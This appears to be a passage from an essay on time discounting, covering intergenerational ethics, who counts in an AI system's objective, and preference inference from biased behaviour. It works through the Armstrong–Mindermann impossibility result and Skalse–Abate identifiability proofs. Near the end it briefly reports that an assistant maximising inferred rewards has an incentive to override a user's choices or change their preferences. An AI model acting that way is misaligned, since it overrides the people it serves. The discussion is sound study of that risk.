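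Ramsey may not have held this view firmly. In an earlier after-dinner talk, he said that the end of the world was so far off that its present value at compound interest was almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* point out that nobody can tell whether he had since changed his mind or was presenting a more respectable view for a journal.

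The argument can also be made without Ramsey. The philosopher Simon Caney bases it on what people are entitled to. He argues that when someone lives doesn't make them more or less deserving, or their needs more or less pressing, so it can't justify giving them a lower moral status. John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, also rejected pure time preference, so the view isn't limited to utilitarians.

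### Parfit and Cowen against the social discount rate

The social discount rate that Parfit opposed reduces the moral importance of effects on people's welfare by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Parfit argued against it in 1983, and he and the economist Tyler Cowen restated the case in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). Remoteness in time correlates with other facts that do matter morally, but Parfit thought the correlation so rough that we should consider those facts directly.

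One reason given for discounting the future is that distant effects are less certain. Parfit's answer was to discount for the uncertainty itself. If we know that a store of nuclear waste will leak in 300 years, the delay gives us no reason to care less about the people it will poison. Beard and Kaczmarek defend a small discount rate for the risk that humanity won't survive to enjoy a benefit, since that risk builds up over time. The economist Nicholas Stern put the risk at 0.1 percent a year, which leaves about an 82 percent chance of surviving 200 years. Someone who cares equally about every generation can accept this rate, because it reflects the chance that no one will be there to benefit.

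Another argument for discounting appeals to opportunity cost. Money that a dam earns early can be worth more than the same sum earned later, because the owners can invest it in the meantime. That is a good reason to discount money, but nobody can invest the pleasure of swimming in a river and collect more of it later. A town that drains its wells could put the savings into a fund to bring water from elsewhere, which would reduce the harm to later residents if it worked. The possibility of such a fund doesn't help them if the town spends the money instead.

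Later people may also be richer than we are. Cowen (2007) argues in *Caring about the Distant Future* that anyone who cares about equality can account for this by giving less weight to benefits for the rich, without a separate discount for time. Parfit added that a discount for time also gives less weight to future people who are poor, because they live alongside richer people. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that those richer people should be the first to help them, as today's billionaires are better placed than the Victorians were to help today's poor. This is a fair point about who should help, but it doesn't make the welfare of future poor people less important.

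Parfit's three other arguments appeal to family ties, the burden on the living and democracy, and all three have since found more careful defenders.

### Discounting by kinship

Mogensen (2019), in *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, thinks that Caney's argument is invalid. A man can care more about his wife than about anyone else because of their relationship, without thinking that other people have a lower moral status or that everyone else should favour her too. The next generation will be our children, or our nieces and nephews, and each generation after that will be more distantly related to us, so perhaps we may give each generation less weight than the one before it.

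Parfit objected that family ties make no difference to how wrong it is to inflict grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. If you could divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, you would have a much stronger reason not to do so if that person were your own child.

Parfit also objected that kinship only adds to the concern we owe everybody, so it can't justify giving a descendant less weight than a living stranger, as a constant discount rate eventually does. Mogensen accepts this and lets the rate fall with time. A falling rate can make a society reverse its plans, but Mogensen doesn't think this matters much, because a society consists of different people at different times, with different loyalties. That reasoning doesn't apply to an individual who reverses a plan, unless Parfit was right that a person's later selves are somewhat like other people.

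Kinship can still justify only limited discounting. At 1.5 percent a year, the rate William Nordhaus used for climate policy, people living 500 years from now count 1/1,710 as much as we do. To justify that by kinship, we would have to value one of ourselves above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that, leaving aside extinction risk, the weight of future people should plausibly never drop below 1/500.

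Kinship also gives people reasons to favour only their own relatives. A resident with no family in the town is no more related to today's neighbours than to the residents of 2200, so kinship gives them no reason to prefer cheap water now. Mogensen tries to overcome this by treating the living as a group. Suppose that Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and the two mothers can save exactly two of them by working together. Neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their two children. Everyone now alive might likewise share a reason to favour the next generation, and from that shared standpoint no future people are strangers. Mogensen leaves open who belongs to this group and whether it can act as one. The idea suits global climate policy much better than it suits an assistant working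 for one household.

Under kinship discounting, the living have less freedom than it first appears. Mogensen thinks morality permits far more partiality towards close relatives than it requires, so a public decision to give later generations more weight than the permitted minimum would be acceptable. But giving them no weight at all would go beyond what kinship can justify. Mogensen therefore disagrees with Ramsey about the correct rate, but accepts that the living are not free to choose whatever weight they like.

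### The burden on the living

The economist Kenneth Arrow imagined an investment that only the first generation can make. Each unit it sacrifices gives a small benefit to every later generation, forever. If all generations count equally, the total benefit outweighs any finite loss, so the first generation should keep investing until it has almost nothing left. Arrow estimated that, without pure time preference, people would have to save at least two thirds of their income, which he thought an unacceptable strain.

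Parfit replied that we should then limit sacrifice directly, by holding that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount. A discount rate sets no such limit, and it can change our choices even when the sacrifice is the same. If the same effort could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later, a discount rate could lead us to prevent the minor one. Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that we will often face this choice, because usually only we can prevent the earlier catastrophe, whereas later generations have some chance of preventing the later one.

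This is the basis of Beard and Kaczmarek's defence of pure time preference. They think philosophers have dismissed it too quickly, by assuming that anyone who favours present welfare must consider it more valuable. In their example, a mining disaster leaves injured miners in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that allows travel only from A to B. Rescuers in A can help people in either shaft, but rescuers in B can help only people in B. If every rescuer showed equal concern for all the injured, those in B would receive more care in total, so they conclude that rescuers in A should favour the injured in A. Similarly, only people alive now can help people alive now, while people in 2200 can receive help from us, from each other and from everyone in between.

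They also consider a miner who passes others who are trapped as she climbs out of a shaft. She can help them more easily than people at the surface can, but it would be unfair to leave all the work to her for that reason. They think it is similarly unfair to expect the living to make every sacrifice that would do more good than harm in the long run. They propose asking the living to pay only when the expected benefits exceed the costs by more than the long-term rate of interest.

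This is a better argument than the claim that later welfare matters less. But it depends on later people being able to help themselves, and sometimes they can't. If an aquifer collapses once the town has drained it, nobody in 2200 can refill it. In that case, only the living can help, and the reasoning about shaft A favours the later residents. Beard and Kaczmarek also leave open what we should do if we are confident that later people who could help will choose not to. Their interest-rate test has a further weakness, because market rates reflect living people's preferences, and the dispute is about whether those preferences should decide the matter.

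Beard and Kaczmarek don't think that pure time preference excuses indifference to human extinction. They think it mainly weakens our duty to make a good future slightly better, and makes it relatively more important to ensure that people have a future at all. Mogensen argues that even giving later people a weight of 1/500 could require great sacrifices from us if there are enough of them. Faster technical progress or a higher η might reduce the burden, but Mogensen allows that we may have to accept it.

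The living poor also have a claim on what the living can spare. In *Time Bias and Altruism*, Sung (2023) argues for helping them by appealing to near bias. People with this bias may care more about themselves than about a stranger, but they also care less about themselves at 80 than about themselves today. If they care about strangers as much as they should, then beyond some future date they care less about their own well-being than about a stranger's suffering now. Sung concludes that they ought to give up some well-being in the distant future to relieve strangers' present suffering. For a fairly well-off person, this could mean accepting a less comfortable retirement to give more money to malnourished children.

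Sung's argument compares living strangers with a person's own later self, so it doesn't directly apply to people who are not yet born. Sung also argues that proper concern for others means sharing their near bias. But that would not justify discounting people in 2200, who will presumably care most about what is happening to them in 2200. Even if future people count equally, a town might do more good by spending its money on children who are starving now than on saving water, and a system with no pure time preference could recommend that.

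### Who counts in an AI system

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, compares several things an AI system could serve, including people's instructions, revealed preferences, interests and values. A system that serves interests needs a rule about whose interests count, and Gabriel asks whether those of people not yet born do. Gabriel expects living people to care less about more distant generations, and concludes that it is better to count future people because they themselves have value.

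Gabriel also argues that more data about living people can't settle the question. What people do, and even what they believe, doesn't establish what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken. So even a perfect model of how much residents care about the people of 2200 wouldn't show how much a system should care about them.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why designers can't leave the decision to the system. Baum discusses systems that follow the combined ethical views of society, such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Designers have to make three decisions before such a system starts:

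- Standing: whose views the system includes.
- Measurement: how it finds out what those views are.
- Aggregation: how it combines them into one view to act on.

Baum compares standing to the right to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained that right when men voted to give it to them. Designers who build a system to ask living people whether future people should count have already excluded future people from that decision. Baum worries less about leaving out children, because their parents have standing and usually look after them. Nobody has a comparable tie to most people in the distant future.

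For example, a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers leaves out the preferences of the people affected by its emissions. Baum cites a study in which the way engineers programmed such cars changed their energy efficiency by 13 percent, which would make a large difference across the world's cars.

Living people's preferences are also hard to measure. Baum notes that the studies reviewed by Frederick and colleagues put people's discount rates anywhere from −6 percent to infinity, partly because researchers measured them differently. If a system used such measurements to set the weight of future generations, its designers' choice of method could decide whether later people counted heavily or not at all. To learn future people's own preferences, a system would have to rely on living proxies who try to represent them. These proxies will probably find it easier to judge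 what people in 2200 will need, such as water, than what they will believe about ethics.

Adding up everyone's interests brings back the problem of sacrifice. Future people could vastly outnumber the living, so if the system counted everyone's interests equally and had no limit on what it could demand, the living might lose every disagreement.

### Democratic legitimacy

Counting future people against the wishes of the living can look undemocratic. Baum quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present citizens. Robinson describes how some economists similarly argue that governments must respect the time preferences of individual citizens.

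Parfit answered by separating two questions. The first is whether a community is justified in caring less about the remote effects of its actions. The second is whether its government should overrule citizens if most of them think this is justified. Democracy matters only to the second question, because a majority can be wrong about the first. The distinction is correct, but it doesn't help designers much, since they also have to decide whether to overrule people, and a technology company has far less authority to do so than an elected government.

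Defenders can reply that leaving future people out is also a decision that nobody voted for. Democracies also limit what a majority can do to people who can't outvote it, usually through constitutional rights. Gabriel thinks that, because people reasonably disagree about morality, we should look for fair ways of choosing principles for AI instead of trying to build in the one true theory. A legislature, perhaps with members whose job is to represent future people, would set the weight between generations more fairly than a company's staff.

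But only living people would take part in that process, and they might give future people very little weight. A defender would then have to either accept the result as legitimate but wrong, or insist on a minimum weight that no majority can remove. The second option is closer to the fourth view, but whoever set the minimum would need some authority to do so.

### What such a system would do

A system built on this view would learn what people like from their behaviour, but not how much later generations matter. With two generations, its objective could be

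W = U₀ + wU₁

where U₀ is the welfare of the living, U₁ is the welfare of later people, and w is the weight of later people's welfare. The system could work as follows:

1. Learn the tastes of living people from their choices, either respecting or correcting their impatience about their own lives.
2. Estimate the interests of later people from what is known about human needs, with help from proxies.
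3. Take w from an argued principle or a public decision, and keep it fixed however users behave.
4. Choose the plan with the highest W among those that don't ask too much of the living.

Suppose fast pumping is worth 10 to the town's current residents and nothing to later ones, while slow pumping is worth 7 to current residents and 30 to later ones. Slow pumping is better whenever w, the weight given to later residents, is above 0.1. If a system inferred a w of 0.02 from current residents' behaviour, it would pump fast, since 10 is more than 7.6. If a public decision had set w at 0.5, the system would pump slowly, since slow pumping would then be worth 22. If the town had also ruled that current residents should lose no more than 2, the system would have to look for a plan in between, because they lose 3 under slow pumping.

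An assistant for one household could obey the town's water limit and, where there was none, use a water-saving default that the user could change. The weight w would matter more in systems that manage a reservoir or help write the town's water policy, because those decisions affect later residents far more than one household's do.

The first step is difficult because people's choices already reflect some concern for their descendants. If a resident saves water for her grandchildren, U₀ includes part of their welfare, and adding wU₁ counts it twice. The designer would have to separate what the resident wants for herself from what she wants for them, but someone worried only about the water bill might behave the same way.

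## Can behaviour show whether impatience is a bias or a value?

Behaviour may not show why someone is impatient. Someone who buys a gym membership and then stays at home may value fitness but be present-biased, or they may be rational and like having a membership but prefer evenings at home.

An observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a person's impatience is a bias or a value. They must also assume something about what people want or how they go wrong. Watching the person for longer and in more situations can rule out many particular explanations of their behaviour, but it doesn't remove the need for such an assumption.

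### Every behaviour has many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a strong version of this claim. They describe a person by a planner p and a reward function R. The pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every possible situation. They assume the best case for the observer, who already knows π completely, so further observation would add nothing.

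A person's observed policy is compatible with any reward function, because one possible planner produces that policy regardless of the rewards. The obvious objection is that nobody should take such a planner seriously.

Scientists usually get rid of silly explanations by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They found that this doesn't help, because three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the same behaviour can be. For the gym member, these are:

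- The person wants nothing. The reward function is 0 everywhere, and the planner ignores it and produces the observed behaviour: (p_π, 0).
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. The reward function R_π gives 1 for the observed action in each situation and 0 for any other, and a greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward: (p_g, R_π).
- The person wants to avoid everything they do. The rewards are those of R_π with the sign reversed, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward: (−p_g, −R_π).

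These explanations differ completely on how often the person goes wrong, which is never if they want to do exactly what they do and always if they want to avoid it.

The absurd explanations are simple because a short program can build them from any explanation that fits, including the true one. Running that explanation's planner on its reward function produces the person's behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three pairs above. None of the pairs can therefore be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits. How much longer depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but that language would already contain the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as finding the largest number in a list.

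Sensible explanations also have opposites that are almost equally simple. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative. For example, a sensible explanation of the gym member's behaviour is that they dislike fees and effort, value fitness, and naively discount the future. The opposite explanation is that they enjoy fees and effort, dread being fit, and always plan for the lowest discounted total reward. The two minus signs cancel, so both explanations predict the same behaviour, and we can't use simplicity to tell whether the person likes being fit.

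Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that sensible explanations are much more complex than absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, experimenters have shown that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, change what people will pay for goods. The effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include that difference. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are irrational. The main result doesn't depend on this conjecture about complexity. Even if sensible and absurd explanations are about equally complex, simplicity is not enough to identify the right one.

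Other measures of simplicity don't seem to do better. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the absurd explanations remain about as simple as before. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, doesn't exclude them either, since each has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a combination of them could still satisfy that rule, such as one in which the person wants nothing on weekdays and exactly what they do at weekends.

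### What an assistant could lose

The regret of a course of action is the gap between the reward it brings and the most that any course of action could have brought. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for a similar problem. Whatever policy π an assistant follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

In words, for some reward function, the assistant's regret is at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose an assistant can book a workout or leave the evening free, and one of these is worth 1 to the person and the other −1. The worst possible regret is 2. An assistant that doesn't know which is which can toss a coin, which gives an expected regret of 1, and no other rule guarantees a smaller expected regret.

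The bound covers every possible reward function, including those of people who dread being fit. It is best read as the risk for a designer who assumes nothing about the reward function. Real designers always assume something, and one who can rule out most of these functions faces a much smaller risk.

### Two readings of the gym member

Explaining the naive gym member's behaviour as present bias keeps the rewards that Skalse and Abate gave, but explaining it as rational requires different ones. Suppose signing up is pleasant enough to be worth 1 after the fee, exercising is worth −1, and everything else is worth 0. Someone with these rewards and no discounting would buy the membership and go home, for a total of 1, because exercising would reduce the total to 0.

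To test the rational reading, the gym could offer a membership for a month when it will be closed. If the person declines, they don't enjoy signing up for its own sake. A defender of the rational reading can answer that the person enjoys being able to go, even though they never do. Another experiment might rule that out too, but a reward function can attach value to any act in any situation, so some version of the rational reading will always fit the person's behaviour.

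Most people would lose patience with these revisions at some point. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that a preference for short explanations can't account for this. The impatience must come from ideas about what people are like, such as that they care more about their health than about paperwork. Armstrong and Mindermann call these ideas normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply them. They compare their result to Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. They also point out that people constantly judge one another irrational, and often agree in these judgements. If so, people must share some of these assumptions.

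Researchers could try to use evolution to separate people's biases from their values, on the assumption that many biases were a good use of limited brainpower in the conditions in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly treats people's goals as roughly the same as what evolution selected for. For example, people who use contraception are not mistaken about their own goals.

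Once an observer adds a normative assumption, ordinary inference works again. Evans and colleagues gave their algorithm a limited set of possible tastes and planners, which excludes someone who wants nothing. Some assumptions are much easier to accept than others. Almost everyone would agree that people don't systematically aim at what they hate, which rules out the person who dreads being fit. But this doesn't distinguish the present-biased gym member from the rational one, since neither aims at what they hate. Distinguishing them takes a more specific assumption, and people who disagree about paternalism are likely to disagree about it.

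Evidence about how a person makes decisions internally might help distinguish a bias from a value. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls instead of folding, against an opponent who has been betting confidently. She may want to win money and have worked out from her cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he is ahead. These opposite aims lead to the same move. Someone who could read her decision procedure would see whether it used the cards or the opponent's manner, but would still have to interpret what each part of the procedure stood for. Similarly, a brain scan that found a separate process for immediate rewards would not settle whether that process is part of what the person wants or interferes with it.

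### When the discount function is known

Suppose a designer makes the necessary assumptions that the person is naive and discounts hyperbolically, and that the observer knows the exact discount function. Skalse and Abate asked how much behaviour would then reveal about the reward function. Like the standard planner, their models allow random mistakes, so the probability of an action rises with Q, its expected discounted total reward.

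Such a person responds only to the gaps between options. If a change in the rewards lowers the Q of every option in a situation by the same amount, the person acts as before and even slips equally often. Skalse and Abate proved that this is exactly the ambiguity that remains for naive agents, and proved the same for sophisticated ones. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ produce the same behaviour if and only if

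Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

where Φ can be any function of the situation s but doesn't depend on the action a. A change of this kind is called potential shaping. They have no equally exact result for resolute agents, whose choice in a situation can depend on how long they took to reach it.

For predicting the same person in the same setting, this ambiguity is harmless. It causes trouble when a system infers rewards using one discount function and then acts on them using another, which is what correcting present bias involves. The recipe that Skalse and Abate use in one of their proofs gives the gym member a second set of rewards:

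| | Original rewards | Altered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | 14 |
| Exercising | −16 | −46 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Going home after buying | 0 | −30 |
| Going home without buying | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic value of buying and exercising | 1 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic value of buying and going home | −1 | −1 |
| Hyperbolic lead of going home over exercising, after buying | 1 | 1 |
| Value of buying and exercising with γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −3.1 |

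The altered rewards raise the reward for buying by 15 and lower the reward for both options after buying by 30. At the start, the hyperbolic discounter gives half weight to rewards one step away, so the loss of 30 counts as 15 and cancels the gain from buying. After the purchase, both options are worse by the same amount, so the choice between them doesn't change. A patient agent with γ = 0.9 counts the loss as 27, which lowers the value of buying and exercising by 12. That agent should join the gym and exercise if the original rewards are right, but go straight home if the altered ones are. For an agent that doesn't discount at all, buying and exercising totals 13 under the original rewards and −2 under the altered ones, so greater patience doesn't remove the conflict.

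The altered rewards could plausibly describe someone who enjoys signing up and then finds the membership a burden whether or not they go, perhaps because it makes them feel guilty. A system that corrects present bias should encourage the person with the original rewards to join and discourage the person with the altered rewards. However much data it had from this setting, the system could not tell which person it was helping. This would matter less if the person had already joined, because a patient agent would then exercise with either set of rewards.

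An assistant that respects impatience doesn't face this problem in the same setting, because it would use the person's own discount function and recommend the same thing with either set of rewards. The ambiguity is therefore a particular difficulty for people who want to correct present bias, even if everyone agrees that present bias is an error.

Skalse and Abate proved two general results of this kind, which apply to naive, sophisticated and resolute agents alike. If two discount functions differ at some delay short enough to matter, there is an environment in which every reward function can be paired with another that leads to the same behaviour under one discount function but different behaviour under the other. If the discount functions differ in the weight they give to the next step, this is true of nearly every environment. The exceptions are environments in which no action affects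 the chance of reaching any later situation where the person still has something to do. This stronger result applies to the usual way of correcting present bias, setting β to 1, because it changes the weight of the next step from βδ to δ.

All these results concern episodic environments, where every possible course of events ends within a fixed number of steps. Skalse and Abate need this restriction because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have an infinite sum, so total value could be infinite in an environment without an end. Human lives do end, so the restriction is less serious than it sounds. But the restriction also means that no situation can recur. An evening at the gym in March and one in April are different situations, and each can have its own rewards. An observer who assumes that a workout is equally tiring in both months is therefore relying on an assumption that is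 not part of the theorems.

A new setting can also distinguish the two sets of rewards. Suppose the gym lets a naive person order a membership one step in advance, which delays every reward by one step. With the original rewards, ordering is worth −1/2 − 16/3 + 30/4, or about 1.7, so the person orders. With the altered rewards, it is worth 14/2 − 46/3 + 30/4, or about −0.8, so they decline. The test works only if a membership ordered in advance gives the same lift as one bought on the spot. It is also less useful for a sophisticated person, who foresees going home and would usually decline with either set of rewards.

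### Assumptions that let an observer learn more

Economists meet the same difficulty when they try to measure β and δ. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) study sophisticated β-δ discounters in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They first show that once the utility of one reference option is fixed at 0, any values of β and δ can explain the observed choices, each pair with its own set of utilities. Choices alone therefore can't show that β is below 1.

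To make progress they use exclusion restrictions. An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some circumstance affects the future consequences of an option without affecting how good the option is right now. Suppose a gym member sometimes has a race coming up, and that a race makes training more useful but leaves tonight's workout just as tiring. If the person exercises more often before a race, tonight's effort can't be the reason. The change must reflect how much they care about the future:

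change in the log-odds of exercising = βδ × extra future value

If a race adds 4 to the benefit that training brings one period later, and the log-odds of exercising rise by 2, then βδ is 0.5. This could mean that β is 0.5 and δ is 1, or that β is 1 and δ is 0.5. If the extra benefit instead arrives two periods later, and nothing the person does in between affects it, its weight is βδ². The log-odds then rise by 2 in the first case but by only 1 in the second.

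This is why Abbring and colleagues need two exclusion restrictions and, when the decisions have a fixed end, at least three periods of data. The restrictions generally give two polynomial equations in β and δ, which usually have a limited number of solutions and sometimes only one. If the equations have no solution, the observer can tell from the data that at least one assumption is wrong.

In practice, the method gives a good estimate of the product βδ but poor estimates of β and δ separately, because the two parameters affect the equations in nearly the same way. This is a problem for a system meant to correct one and keep the other. Abbring and colleagues intended to apply the method to purchases of margarine. They assume that the prices of rival brands don't affect how much a shopper likes a given brand today but do help predict the cost of staying loyal to it later. An earlier analysis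 of the same data, which assumed exponential discounting, found a weekly discount factor of 0.41. A shopper with that factor would give a benefit four weeks away less than 3 percent of its full weight, which seems more likely to reflect inattention to margarine than a general attitude to the future. The 2025 version leaves out the estimates of present bias because the surviving authors can no longer access the data.

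Even a preference reversal doesn't prove present bias without some restriction on utility. Abbring and colleagues discuss Thaler's example of people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but would wait the extra day for two apples if both dates were a year away. These people may be hungrier today than they expect to be in a year. To infer present bias, an observer has to assume that they would enjoy apples equally on all these dates. Abbring and colleagues suggest that future work should build more directly on reversals or on people's willingness to restrict their own later choices.

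An observer can also learn from several people who want the same thing but differ in patience. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, give the example of intensive care doctors who share a goal but differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. If an observer knows each expert's discount factor, two experts can be enough to identify the shared reward function up to a constant. Yao and colleagues studied the case where the observer has to infer the discount factors too.

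In a small test environment with two experts, every pair of discount factors tested could explain the experts' behaviour when combined with some reward function. About 40 percent of those reward functions performed badly on new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted the behaviour, both in that environment and in two others. Each additional expert adds more equations than unknowns, so fewer wrong discount factors fit. But one of the two learning algorithms tested still recovered only the order of the experts' patience, not their exact discount factors.

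This approach depends mainly on the assumption that everyone has the same reward function. An observer who applied it to gym members would attribute every difference in attendance to patience, and none to how much people like exercise. O'Donoghue and Rabin warned against a similar mistake about smokers. A designer could instead treat one person's calm and tempted moments as two experts with a shared reward function, but the dispute is about whether the person wants the same things at both moments. Yao and colleagues also assume that every expert discounts exponentially, so none of their experts has present bias.

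Abdel Sadek and colleagues relax a different assumption, that people already know what is good for them. In one of their models, the observer knows only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. The observer can then, in general, learn only which action is best. Someone who always orders the same dish may love it and hate everything else, or may like all the dishes equally, and their orders would be the same either way.

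The other model is more informative. The person's estimates of the rewards become accurate over time, and they choose better options more often but still make occasional slips. An observer can then infer how much they like each option from how often they choose it. Suppose someone settles into watching thrillers 60 percent of the time, comedies 30 percent and documentaries 10 percent. With a reliability of 1, thrillers are worth ln(60/30), or about 0.7, more than comedies, and comedies are worth ln(30/10), or about 1.1, more than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the person learns quickly enough. When choices have later consequences, the observer can infer the long-run value of each action in the same way.

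This is possible because the models assume that errors fade with experience. That assumption suits a film fan who is still exploring, but not someone with lasting present bias. If someone has skipped the gym every Tuesday for ten years, this observer would infer that they have finished learning and don't want to go. The models also leave out discounting. They can help an observer distinguish inexperience from taste, but not present bias from taste.

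### The price of a wrong model

An assistant might start out 50 percent sure that its user values fitness. It assumes that people who value fitness mistakenly go home on 20 percent of evenings, and that everyone else goes home on 80 percent. After the user goes home five evenings in a row, the assistant is 99.9 percent sure that the user doesn't value fitness. But if people who value fitness are so present-biased that they also go home on 80 percent of evenings, the five evenings give no evidence about whether the user values fitness, and the assistant would have done better to ignore them.

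*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that this can happen quite generally. The study used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check an inference. Each simulated person had a reward function and one of several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and a form of hyperbolic discounting. An observer watched the person act and calculated how probable each possible reward function was. The main tests used 20 random environments, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions.

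When the observer assumed a biased person was rational apart from random mistakes, it sometimes ended up further from the truth than if it had made no inference. In one case, a simulated person on a grid could look only a few steps ahead, so they walked to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. An observer that assumed the person had seen both rewards concluded that the nearby one was worth nearly as much to them as the larger one.

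Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, if the observer models the bias correctly. Nearly every type of bias had this effect at some strength, given enough data. In another simulation, a driver with one of four possible reward functions merged into traffic. The observer's score was equivalent to giving the true reward function a probability of about 50 percent when the driver planned 3 steps ahead, 44 percent for 5 steps and 25 percent for 7, which is no better than guessing. The driver who planned furthest ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward function. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed revealed that preference by trying to overtake off the road.

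In the gym example, after buying, the hyperbolic discounter exercises only if the benefit is worth more than 32, while a patient agent with γ = 0.9 exercises if it is worth more than about 18. If the benefit is either 30 or 40, the patient agent goes in both cases and the hyperbolic discounter goes only for 40, so the observer can learn which it is only from the hyperbolic discounter. If the benefit is either 10 or 20, the observer can learn which it is only from the patient agent, because the hyperbolic discounter goes in neither case. Whether bias helps therefore depends on what the observer is trying to distinguish.

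Chan and colleagues found that an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often inferred preferences much better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. This is encouraging for designers who can estimate β only roughly. But the researchers decided in advance what each simulated person wanted and which part of the planner was the bias. Their experiments therefore show how much harm it does to confuse bias with preference, but not how to tell them apart in a real person.

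The harm could be greater if the assistant can influence its user. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if people pursue their assumed rewards imperfectly, an assistant that maximises those rewards gains by overriding their choices, even if only to make them pursue the rewards better. If a designer has wrongly classed someone's love of quiet evenings as a bias, the assistant then has an incentive to change it. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the formalism doesn't represent a person's interest in running their own life, so a designer who cares about that has to add it.

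### Facts about the person and judgements about error

Much of the disagreement about a particular gym member is empirical. Researchers can test whether the member's plans reverse, how steeply their concern for future outcomes falls with delay, and whether that concern changes when they get better information. They can also ask the member to forecast next month's attendance, or offer a bet on it, to learn whether the member expects to go. A naive member, who doesn't foresee their own impatience, will lose that bet. Calling their forecast a mistake requires only the very weak normative assumption that people who plan around a forecast want it to be accurate.

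Suppose the researchers finish this work and two designers accept every result. They agree that β is 0.5 and that the member is naive, will skip the gym on Tuesday and will regret it on Wednesday. One designer treats β as part of the planner and builds an assistant that presses the member to go. The other thinks people really do want rest more when they can have it immediately, and builds an assistant that leaves the member alone. Both designers predict the same behaviour, so nothing the member does could show which of them is right.

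Asking the member can't settle the question empirically, because answers are behaviour too. A designer who gives Wednesday's regret priority over Tuesday's choice is assuming that the regret better expresses what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann add that something as trivial as the order of the questions can change people's accounts of their own values. Relying on a person's reflection is still reasonable, and may well be the best assumption available, but it is justified by an idea about respect for people, which a designer can defend by argument but can't confirm by experiment.

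What a person does and says affects how much a designer must assume to justify correcting their impatience. If a smoker spends almost the whole day wanting to quit, the designer need only assume that a lasting wish counts for more than a brief one. But Proximus never regrets his impatience, so to correct it, the designer would have to assume that caring more about the near future is an error in itself, and nothing Proximus does or says could support that.

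## Does impatience come from taste, uncertainty or poor foresight?

Suppose three people each choose a $60 refund today over a $100 refund in 60 days. One likes having things sooner. Another doubts that the shop will survive that long. The third has only a vague idea of what they will need in two months, so the larger sum doesn't appeal to them much. An assistant should learn something different from each person, even though they all made the same choice.

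The first person's impatience is a taste, which may belong in the assistant's objective, although philosophers disagree about whether it is rational. The second person's comes from a belief, which an assistant that knows more about the shop's finances should replace with a better one. The third person's comes from a poor forecast, which the assistant should improve on instead of copying. The assistant can depart from the second and third people's choices without treating impatience as a fault, because both would probably choose differently if they knew what it knows. The dispute over whether to respect or correct impatience is then only about the taste that remains after the assistant accounts for risk and foresight.

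### How large is present bias?

Present bias seems to be small for money. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, by Cheung, Tymula and Wang, combined 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972), after correcting for researchers' tendency to report stronger results. Someone with that β and no long-run impatience values $110 tomorrow at about $103 today, so they would wait for it rather than take $100 now. They would prefer the $100 only if their β were below about 0.91.

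For rewards other than money, β was 0.750, with an interval from 0.643 to 0.857 and no sign of selective reporting. Cheung and colleagues found that present bias for effort was stronger than for money but weaker than for consumption.

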